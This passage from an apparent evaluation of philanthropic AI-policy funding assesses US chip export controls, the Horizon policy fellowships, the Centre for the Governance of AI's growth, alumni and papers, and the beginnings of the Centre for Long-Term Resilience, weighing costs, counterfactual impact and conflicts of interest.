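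Chinese chipmakers have made progress since. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, says that by 2026 Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen for 7 nm chips and SMIC had pushed imported machines beyond their rated limits. It also says, however, that the controls delayed China by years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which looks for lessons in the West's restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc, says Huawei recovered from American sanctions "arguably stronger" and with its own operating system.

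American limits on exports of encryption software and ordinary processors also encouraged foreign competitors, but those markets had substitutes. Nobody outside the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and in 2021 Khan's colleagues at CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial one. The older cases are therefore a stronger warning about controls on finished chips, which Khan's plan would have kept narrow, than about controls on the most advanced tools.

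The remaining objection is that the controls made the United States and China less willing to cooperate. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has accused the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement, and suppression", and Dohmen and colleagues think the controls contributed to that view. Relations were already bad, so nobody can tell how much the controls worsened them. But an agreement on dangerous AI would need some trust on both sides, and Open Philanthropy had listed arms races among the risks that worried it most. Even a small increase in hostility could outweigh several months of delay.

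### Grantees on both sides

Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that its grantees disagree about the semiconductor export controls. In a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) writes that Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, opposed the controls, while several CSET researchers supported them. Berger offers this as evidence that the organisation does not impose a view. It is good evidence, but it also means that the two grantees were probably working against each other.

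Opinions on the controls varied within both think tanks. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), published two months after the rules came out, argued that the administration had got their scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. Martijn Rasser directed CNAS's technology programme, and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, was a non-resident fellow at CSET (CSET, 2022). When the bureau tightened the rules a year later, CNAS staff called them justified on security grounds but warned that they made it harder for America to compete worldwide (CNAS, 2023).

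The *Foreign Affairs* article deserves more weight than the other CSET-linked judgement, because Dohmen and colleagues wrote after almost two years of evidence and had little to gain from criticising a policy associated with their own institute. They expected the controls to do little against China's military, which mostly uses older chips and could smuggle in any others it needed. They estimated that 3,500 of Nvidia's best chips, about 0.25% of a year's shipments, would be enough to train a fairly advanced language model. They expected a larger but temporary effect on China's economy, at a high cost.

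They wanted the government to treat the delay as a temporary opportunity and spend more on American research, including new kinds of computing, but they did not call for it to repeal the controls. That advice has a drawback for a funder worried about catastrophe, because it would use the time to develop the technology faster. Rasser and Wolf, like Dohmen and colleagues, judged the controls mainly by their effect on America's security and competitive position. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy had paid, directly or indirectly, seriously debated the policy but wrote little about the risk of catastrophe, which Open Philanthropy cared about most.

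### What to enter for the controls

A fair evaluator should estimate the value of CSET's influence as a range from harm to benefit. If the controls' effect on catastrophic risk lies between 100 units of harm and 100 units of good, and CSET raised the chance of their adoption by 10 to 30 percentage points, then CSET's share lies between 30 units of harm and 30 units of good. Attributing more influence to CSET widens this range but leaves its midpoint at zero, so anyone who gives CSET most of the credit also has to accept most of the possible blame.

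The central estimate depends largely on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives before China can make its own advanced chipmaking tools, the controls delay China during the years that matter, and Chinese self-sufficiency comes too late to do much damage. If it arrives in the 2040s, the United States may have given up lasting leverage for a few years' advantage. AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that the earlier date now looks much more likely than it did when Khan was writing, which favours the controls. But there is little sign that anyone is using the lead to be more careful. These considerations roughly offset each other, so an entry centred on zero or slightly above it seems about right.

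This entry should be rated higher if a count shows that few chips reached China, or if the two governments make an agreement that relies on tracking chips. It should be rated lower if a Chinese factory mass-produces advanced chips with Chinese lithography machines, especially before 2031, the earliest date implied by CSET's estimate.

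## Paying for people: technology policy fellowships in Washington

CSET influenced chip policy partly through staff who left for the White House. Policy fellowships fund such moves directly. The funder chooses people who understand a technology, teaches them how government works, and covers their salaries while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. In 2021 Open Philanthropy set up a fellowship programme, which soon became a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon has since selected more than 110 fellows.

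### From application to placement

In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and related technologies and wanted to try working on American policy. It expected most fellows to have no policy experience. Applicants sent a CV, essays and a statement of motivation, and eventually had to choose between working in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank.

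Fellows bound for think tanks and agencies trained part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and spent a weekend in Washington. They practised writing for officials, learned how the institutions worked and identified offices that might suit them. They could keep their jobs or stay on their degree courses during the training. They then had two months to find a host. The organisers made introductions and coached them for interviews, but anyone who found no host had to leave the programme. Fellows seeking posts in Congress moved to Washington for three weeks of paid, full-time training with a partner organisation, followed by three weeks of interviews with offices. Junior fellows initially spent six months at a think tank, while the others spent a year in their posts. Both groups could renew for a second term.

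Horizon has kept most of this design. Its 2027 fellowship offers $78,000 a year to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, according to the call reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The senior level is new and is for people with about 12 years' experience or more. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, and those who have to move can claim up to $3,000.

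Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he did not want low pay to put people off applying, but that high pay would attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Most fellows earned $105,000 at the time. The new senior rate is close to the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, so Horizon cannot raise it much without attracting people who would not take a government job at lower pay.

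### Who pays, and under what rules

In 2022 Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organisation. Horizon now provides the salaries. The host supervises the fellow and decides what they work on, and it gets a full-time expert without having to pay for one.

The legal basis for placing fellows in federal agencies is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a nonprofit lend people to the government and keep paying them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* applies the same law to Congress, but members' offices follow their own chamber's rules.

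The House Ethics Committee allows a House office to accept the temporary services of a fellow in a mid-career education programme if the fellow's employer pays their salary. The organisation running the programme should have no affiliation with a congressional office and should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members and their staff may not raise or hand out money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices, which stops them from using donors to enlarge their staff. The Senate has separate rules, and only those applied at first, because both congressional fellows in the 2022 class went there.

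Written sponsorship identifies the organisation that runs a fellowship, but an office may still not know who funded that organisation. Watchdogs and journalists have attacked Horizon's fellowships as a conflict of interest partly for this reason.

### The first class and its cost

Open Philanthropy announced 15 fellows in 2022, ten in AI and five in biosecurity.

| Host | AI | Biosecurity | Total |
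|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and similar institutes | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Executive branch | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Only three AI specialists went to work in government. Open Philanthropy paid for one of the think-tank fellows, Krystal Jackson, to do a second fellowship at CSET, an institute it already supported.

The grant of $2,869,940 comes to about $191,000 per fellow. Open Philanthropy says the money went to fellows and some of their hosts, and covered other costs of running the programme. Good Ventures refers to "some other costs" in its notice of the grant, so the total may leave out part of what Open Philanthropy spent on staff. It also leaves out the time that hosts spent supervising fellows and that candidates spent on applications and unpaid training.

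The average also counts a six-month post as a full year. Four of the 15 were junior fellows, so the first terms came to 13 years of work, at about $221,000 a year. If every fellow renewed and the same grant paid for it, the total was 26 years, at about $110,000 a year. The actual figure is probably in between. At Horizon's 2023 salaries, first terms would have cost about $1.3 million in basic pay and two full terms about $2.6 million, so the grant could have covered some renewals.

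Lisa Einstein's career is the best example in the scheme's favour. Einstein came to the fellowship from a double master's course at Stanford in computer science and international policy, and spent it at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American networks. In August 2024 the agency named Einstein its first chief AI officer. Einstein had previously led a research team for H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and might well have reached government without the fellowship. The fellowship more likely affected which agency Einstein joined, and how soon.

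Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office to work on technology, energy and the Senate's AI caucus. A senator's office would normally struggle to hire someone with that background.

The clearest account of what a fellow did concerns the COVID response, not AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one fellow had helped to run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. This was presumably Katarina Watney, the only member of the class at that department. The work was useful whatever one thinks about AI regulation, but it is not evidence that the AI placements improved policy.

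### Horizon's growth

Zwetsloot got the idea at CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped to recruit staff. Applicants who understood the technology often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He had few programmes to send the technical applicants to. Open Philanthropy, which knew him through CSET, agreed to house a trial before he had set up a legal entity. After one round he turned the trial into an independent nonprofit, which spent $2.66 million in its first year.

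Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million and Open Philanthropy's political arm gave $100,000, together about 40% of the total. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that can hide the original donor's name. Zwetsloot wanted Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, but the filings don't show how far he has succeeded.

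By 2024 Horizon had assets of $20.0 million, 68% more than a year earlier, according to Grantable. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, argues that the work could readily expand with more money. That may be true, but Horizon can pay for a good deal of expansion from its reserves before it needs another donor.

The number of fellows has grown from 15 in the first class to 35 in 2026. Almost all the figures on what happened to them come from Horizon.

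| Source | Fellows | Found a host | Stayed in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, undated | More than 50 placed | 100% | 100% of those who had finished |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, job advertisement, 2026 | More than 80 placed since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 | 100% | "A large majority" |
| Binghamton University, July 2026, from Horizon's text | More than 100 fellows and alumni | Nearly 100% | Over 90%, in full-time policy or government jobs |

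Under the 2021 rules, candidates officially became fellows only when they had found a host, so every fellow had a placement by definition. A more useful measure is the share of people entering training who found a host. Horizon's matching rate of nearly 100% is impressive if it measures that share.

The fall in retention from 100% to over 90% is not worrying, since the earlier figure covered fewer people. Neither figure measures how many stayed in government, because Horizon also counts policy jobs outside it. An alumnus who moves from one think tank to another counts as staying in policy, even if they have never worked in government.

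### Would they have entered policy anyway?

Because the selectors look for people who want to work in policy, many fellows would have done so without the fellowship. At least seven of the first 15 had already held a job or fellowship in government or policy. Jess Rogers had worked on nonproliferation at the State Department, and Watney had managed projects for the departments of Defense and State as a contractor. Joseph Keller had directed relations with Congress and federal agencies for the American Psychological Association. If all three are still in policy, Horizon can truthfully count them as retained, but the fellowship may have made little difference to whether they stayed.

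Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak well of a program that chose and paid them. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

Better evidence comes from other fellowships. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American schemes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but received no offer or found no placement. Linos and colleagues used public professional profiles to follow careers before and after the application, then compared the change in the rate of government employment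 among fellows with the change among finalists. This removes the effect of any steady difference between the groups, such as a lasting preference for public service.

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the programme began. Many of the finalists who stayed out of government worked in universities, consulting or private companies. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period, so a high retention rate among fellows would have been a misleading measure of impact.

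The two groups may still have differed in ways that make the fellowship look more effective than it was. The selectors may have picked people who would have advanced quickly in government anyway, and some finalists went without a place because no office wanted them.

A 30-point effect in the first Open Philanthropy class would mean about 4.5 more people in government the year after, at a cost of $640,000 each. Crediting the grant with 90% of the class would raise the count to 13.5 people, at $213,000 each. Both figures ignore the work that fellows did during their placements, which the grant also paid for.

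The true effect could be smaller than 30 points, because two-thirds of the first class went to think tanks, which are a less direct route into government than an agency job. It could also be larger, because AI specialists have unusually well-paid alternatives. Founders Pledge notes that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. People who apply for a policy fellowship are not typical of that group, but some might have gone to a technology company if they had been turned down.

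Horizon could settle much of this by tracking its own finalists. Suppose that 90% of the 35 fellows in the 2026 class were working in policy a year after their placements, compared with 60% of 35 rejected finalists. The estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 49, so a single class would be enough to detect an effect of that size. Looking up the finalists' public profiles would take little more than an afternoon.

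### The older fellowships

Similar schemes existed before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and TechCongress places technologists there. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes its sixteenth cohort, 15 people who started in 2026 and advise on subjects such as AI, privacy and export controls. Linos and colleagues did not include either scheme among the four they studied.

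Horizon's congressional fellows probably added to those from AAAS and TechCongress rather than displacing them, because there were more offices willing to host fellows than there were funded fellows. According to figures that Open Philanthropy collected for its 2021 call, 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and in 2020 TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected. This demand does not show how much the fellows were worth to the offices, though, because the offices did not have to pay for them.

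Some people have held fellowships in more than one of these programmes. Keller, for example, had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation before joining Open Philanthropy's first class. A funder who added up the programmes' successful alumni would therefore count some people twice.

Horizon also gives money to its predecessors. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Open Philanthropy could have relied on these organisations from the start and avoided the cost of building another, but building one gave it a programme designed for AI and biosecurity, with places in all three kinds of host. AAAS and TechCongress could have expanded, but they serve many fields and would have had less reason to concentrate on those two.

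After four years of Horizon fellows, Congress has hired few AI specialists of its own. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported in October that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff. In most members' offices, the staff member who handles AI also handles other subjects, and technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. Zwetsloot himself said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that government needed permanent expertise. Because offices get fellows for free, the fellowships may even let them delay paying for permanent experts.

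### Why a fellowship seems safer than a campaign

A fellowship, like other spending on policy capacity, leaves the choice of policy to the host rather than the funder. Horizon takes no policy positions and says it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. The Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told the paper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

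This variety limits the harm the fellows could do together. Suppose 100 fellows each move policy by one unit, with an even chance that the change is good or bad. If their mistakes are independent, the good and bad changes mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 10 units. If they all make the same judgement, the total is 100 units of good or 100 of harm. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two fellows raises the standard deviation to about 33 units. The expected value is zero in every case, so a funder concerned only with averages would be indifferent, but one that especially feared a disaster would want fellows who disagreed.

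There are reasons to expect some agreement. The 2021 call appealed to people concerned with the long-term effects of technology, and several of the first fellows came from institutions that study catastrophic risks. Cooke had worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and held a research fellowship at GovAI, Pouget had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Pannu had held a position at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but applicants are still self-selected.

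Fellows also choose which hosts to pursue, and the hosts have their own policies. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who did work "supporting export controls", and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security who researched whether such controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both then received offers to stay in government. Even if nobody at Horizon told them what to think, the fellowship may have added staff to one side of the dispute over export controls, where the right answer is still unclear.

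Senator Jim Banks's case is weaker evidence of influence. Banks had a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks had other staff, and chip controls already had support in both parties, so the fellow's presence shows only that the fellow could have contributed.

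Horizon's newest scheme leaves the host office less to decide. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised in July 2026, recruits experienced people to work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible. That makes sense if the government is short of experts in an emergency. But a funder of this scheme has already chosen the problem and the branch of government, and has much less time to find out whether the officials its fellows will serve are about to make a mistake.

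## Academic field-building: Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and its alumni

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains people to do research on AI policy and helps them find jobs where they can use it, whereas Horizon's fellows help an office with whatever it is working on. GovAI began in 2016 as a political scientist's research group at Yale. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff and was receiving about 18,000 applications a year for its fellowships.

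### From Yale to Oxford, and out again

GovAI traces its history to the group on the global politics of AI that Allan Dafoe started at Yale. According to Open Philanthropy, its 2017 gifts to Yale paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. They also covered Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI, directed by Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's survival, especially from advanced AI. In 2017 Dafoe set up a governance programme there that became GovAI in 2018.

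Some of the group's money came through FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes a grant of about $2.0 million, most of it for reserves, so that FHI could offer jobs before knowing whether its next academic grant would arrive. A later Open Philanthropy write-up, also titled *Future of Humanity Institute*, describes a much larger award in July 2018, partly to attract and keep staff for the governance programme.

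| Date | Recipient | Amount from Open Philanthropy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support |
| July 2017 | Yale University | $299,320 | Dafoe's research |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | $429,770 | Continuation of Dafoe's research |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visiting researchers |
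| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years | Research and a talent pipeline |
| 2023 | GovAI | $3,000,000 | General support |
| 2024 | GovAI | $3,500,000 in three grants | General support |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $3,436,820 in two grants | General support and field-building |
| June 2025 | GovAI | About $2,800,000 | General support |

Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of each FHI grant supported AI governance. The two FHI grants in the table could therefore have provided up to about $5 million for that work, compared with $3.7 million from the four other grants made before 2023. Open Philanthropy also lists two small grants to GovAI, for a workshop and a research assistant. About four-fifths of the money it has given in grants that name GovAI came in 2023 or later.

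In 2017 Open Philanthropy had four reservations about FHI: its junior researchers had little supervision, much of its best work came from Bostrom alone, and it had limited policy experience and limited technical knowledge. The greatest danger turned out to be the university, which none of these reservations concerned. By FHI's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed in April 2024.

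GovAI survived because it had already left Oxford. In 2021 Dafoe wanted to take a senior job at the AI laboratory DeepMind, but Oxford told GovAI he could not hold both posts. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the original Yale group, took over, and GovAI became a non-profit outside the university. The charity Effective Ventures held its money and handled its administration until GovAI set up its own legal entities in 2024.

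Oxford gave an unknown group a respected affiliation and experienced academics to work with, which would have been hard to buy in 2017. Open Philanthropy has since funded Oxford again, listing $5.4 million for the university's AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, used to lead GovAI's work on international governance. Leaving also meant more administrative work for GovAI, whose operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly to take over what Effective Ventures had done. A funder can reasonably accept a university host, but it should find out beforehand whether the staff could leave and take the project with them.

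### Research as a way to build a field

In his September 2020 essay *AI Governance*, Dafoe described a two-stage "asset-decision" model of how such research has an effect. In this model, company heads, generals, diplomats or heads of state will at some point make important decisions about AI, and research done beforehand can supply assets that help them decide well. An asset may be a technical solution, an insight, a competent adviser, or the reputation and contacts that get an adviser a hearing.

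In his field-building model, Dafoe thought that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from training researchers, finding out who was good, giving them credentials and connecting them with each other. People usually value research for its answers, which works for a vaccine because everyone knows what the research should produce. The percentage is a guess by the head of an institute that did all these things.

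The models suited a funder that did not know which policies to support. Suppose one of ten possible decisions will be crucial, and each is equally likely. A report on one of them, worth 100 units if that decision turns out to be the crucial one, has an expected value of 10. An expert whose advice would be worth 30 units on six of the ten has an expected value of 18, so the expert is the better investment.

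But if the expert is wrong a quarter of the time, and bad advice hurts as much as good advice helps, the expected value falls to 9. A funder that pays for assets still has to judge whose advice to trust, even though it doesn't have to predict the decision.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy said its priorities overlapped with Dafoe's but were not identical. It funded GovAI for field-building as well as research.

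### From applicant to post

GovAI's pipeline starts with a three-month fellowship. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* says that fellows choose a research project and meet a supervisor every week. They also question experts, attend workshops, show each other unfinished work and discuss possible jobs with GovAI's staff. Fellows get much closer supervision than Open Philanthropy had found at FHI.

People who want more time can apply to be research scholars for a year. Scholars may publish papers, advise officials or start new organisations. GovAI lends some of them to Britain's technology department or to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A few stay on as research fellows, who now get two-year contracts.

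The numbers come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

| Year | Three-month fellows | Applications | Spending | Full-time staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | $3.9 million | About 20 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | $6.07 million | 30 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | $11.9 million | 40 |

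(Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year, but the growth rates elsewhere in the report fit 81.)

The fellowship started with a cohort of four, so the grants made before 2023 probably trained only a few dozen people. Later grants funded most of the large cohorts. But the earlier grants also paid for the staff and methods that let GovAI expand quickly once applicants and money arrived.

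Lennart Heim is the best example from the early years. He joined as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a member of staff, and within two years was a leading specialist in compute governance, the use of computing hardware to control AI. He then left to run a team at RAND. Others from the first group of research scholars later led a team at Demos, a British think tank, and founded an organisation that arranges talks on AI between American and Chinese researchers.

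Former fellows have gone on to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Jade Leung, who worked at GovAI in its early years and later at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser by November 2025.

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Horizon's retention rate is higher, at over 90%, but Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government.

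In a 2024 survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. Satisfied alumni may have been more likely to reply, though. GovAI also accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, so, as with Horizon, it is harder to separate the fellowship's effect from the effect of selection.

Adding up the successes of GovAI and other fellowship programmes would count some careers twice, as with the Washington fellowships. Claire Dennis was an American diplomat and a consultant at the United Nations before she became a research scholar at GovAI, and she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA, a similar programme, describes her as one of its own successes in *Alumni outcomes* because she had also held a fellowship there. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine programmes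 including GovAI's, found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

GovAI has now built a database of its alumni's careers. Like Horizon, it could add its rejected finalists, but it would learn more by choosing at random among applicants its selectors could not rank. With 18,000 applications, it must have many such applicants, and those not chosen would form a fair comparison group at almost no cost.

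### Two papers and what became of them

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. It deals with the most capable general-purpose models, which are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and the abilities may spread to other developers. The paper proposes safety standards, including risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny. It also considers ways to enforce them, up to requiring a licence.

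Within weeks, a witness cited the paper in Senate testimony. GovAI reports that it was also cited in House testimony and in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. Several of the standards later became law in some form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California and New York have passed narrower rules for large developers. None of these laws includes the paper's strongest option, which was to require a licence to release a model.

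These measures did not originate with the paper, though it may have helped officials think the problem through. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and the European Parliament had voted for obligations on such models in June.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues, including GovAI researchers, came out the same month as that request. It argues that developers should test whether a model could do serious damage, for instance by helping with a cyberattack, and whether it is inclined to do so. They should then use the results in deciding whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how well to secure it.

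Leading companies adopted this approach. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how the companies will stay below them. GovAI advised some of them on their drafts. But here too the practice began before the paper. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers had checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

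The tests became common practice, but firm obligations to stop after a bad result were much less common. The Seoul promises were voluntary, and GovAI's researchers have since criticised policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model.

GovAI's research most clearly influenced rules through Anderljung. From 2024 he was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. This supports Dafoe's view that a researcher's standing can matter more than any paper. If Anderljung had not held the post, somebody else would have, so GovAI's contribution is the difference between his drafting and that person's, which nobody has measured.

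An evaluator could easily give GovAI too much credit for its work on computing hardware. In 2023 Janet Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies verify who their largest customers are. In its annual report, GovAI describes this as a measure that the American government was exploring and links to a presidential order on foreign cloud customers, but that order dates from January 2021, before the proposal. Egan and Heim also wrote about customers who get access to restricted chips by renting them, a gap that the Commerce Department closed in November 2026. The Megaspeed scandal explains the timing of that rule better than their 2023 proposal does.

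### Too close to the companies, and to each other

Many of the people GovAI trained or employed now work for the companies it studies. Dafoe is a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI. Two other early staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, went to Anthropic. Until 2024 Dafoe was also GovAI's president and sat on its advisory board, so a manager at one of the leading AI companies helped oversee an institute that advised governments on regulating such companies. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. A licence that only large companies could afford might have protected their employers from competition.

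Dafoe defended his own move to DeepMind in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He had already been advising DeepMind's founders informally and thought he could do more from inside, where he would understand the decisions they faced and reach more of the people making them. This follows from the asset-decision model, since companies make many of the decisions that matter. But an employee has a salary, shares and colleagues to consider, and the company can ignore advice it doesn't like.

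Under the field-building model, someone who moves to a company counts as a success, whether they change the company's decisions or merely help it look responsible. GovAI's 60% figure combines alumni who work for AI companies, governments and independent institutes. GovAI could at least publish the number in each group.

Some evidence suggests that these ties have not silenced GovAI. Its researchers have proposed that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, which the companies may not welcome, and have published work on the case for supervising developers much as financial regulators supervise banks. But a proposal that applies to every company is easier to write than a report accusing one of them of breaking its promises.

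People in the field also share a funder and much of their outlook. GovAI named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date, and in 2024 expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years. Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI dated 2025 come to about $6.2 million, a little over half of what GovAI spent that year, though some of the money may be for later years. This dependence is a political weakness, but a funder without strategic clarity has a more basic reason to worry about it, which is that a mistaken assumption may go unchallenged for years if the same people choose the researchers, pay them and judge their work.

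The overlap extends to GovAI's board and affiliates. Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on its advisory board until 2024. Toner, who used to work for Open Philanthropy and now runs CSET, is still a GovAI director. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, is head of AI policy at CLTR and a GovAI affiliate (GovAI, *Jess Whittlestone*). An official who heard the same advice from CSET, CLTR and GovAI might take it for three independent opinions.

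In the early years there was little alternative, since hardly anyone else would pay for the work or knew enough to oversee it. GovAI has since tried to involve a wider range of people. Its other funders now include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, although both also belong to the community concerned with AI risk. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how new technologies shift the balance of power between countries, joined the board. More applicants now have long careers in other fields, and they may bring in more disagreement than new donors do.

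### GovAI in 2026

GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025. It planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026, support 18 to 20 research scholars and expand its research team by a quarter to a half. It also planned an office in Washington, where it now runs fellowships and a part-time course for people already working in policy.

GovAI used to train only researchers, but a new version of its fellowship is for people who want to work in communications, management or operations, which are now some of the hardest jobs in the field to fill. It also offers a year's salary and $150,000 from partner funders to people who want to start an organisation. In 2021 Muehlhauser struggled to find enough good projects to fund. By November 2026 GovAI was advertising that there was more money than ever for ambitious projects and too few organisations to carry them out.

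Some of its recent research addresses the kind of uncertainty that made funders hesitate. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti tried to use tests of AI models' biological knowledge to estimate risk. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six specialists and five experienced forecasters arrived at similar central estimates, but with wide ranges. Even a rough estimate like this lets a government compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it might prevent.

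Other GovAI researchers now study AI's effects on jobs, American exports and the cost of data centres. One report found that a large data centre would cost about as much to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. That finding helps officials decide where American companies should build, but is of little use in deciding whether they should build faster.

In the introduction to the 2025 report, Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems "are developed quickly and adopted widely", and then how they can protect the public. In 2020 Muehlhauser had given faster AI development as an example of a goal that might do either good or harm. GovAI may have good reasons to favour faster development of clearly useful systems, but the same chips, data centres and engineers also produce the models whose risks Righetti was trying to estimate. Helping companies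 build useful systems sooner may therefore speed up the dangerous ones too.

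## Groundwork in Britain: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience before the Frontier AI Taskforce

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) tried to influence the British government much as CSET tried to influence the American one, but with about 4% of the money. Two people who had worked in government started it, and it borrowed most of its early expertise from universities. Its supporters credit it with preparing Britain to act on AI risk in 2023, when the government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce.

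### Former officials with a small budget

Angus Mercer, co-founder and chief executive of CLTR, is a lawyer by training. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, he had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and had advised and written speeches in the secretary of state's office. Before that he had helped to run a public affairs consultancy. Sophie Dannreuther, the other founder, had worked in seven departments, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*, the last of them the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. They knew, as few academics do, how departments write their strategies.

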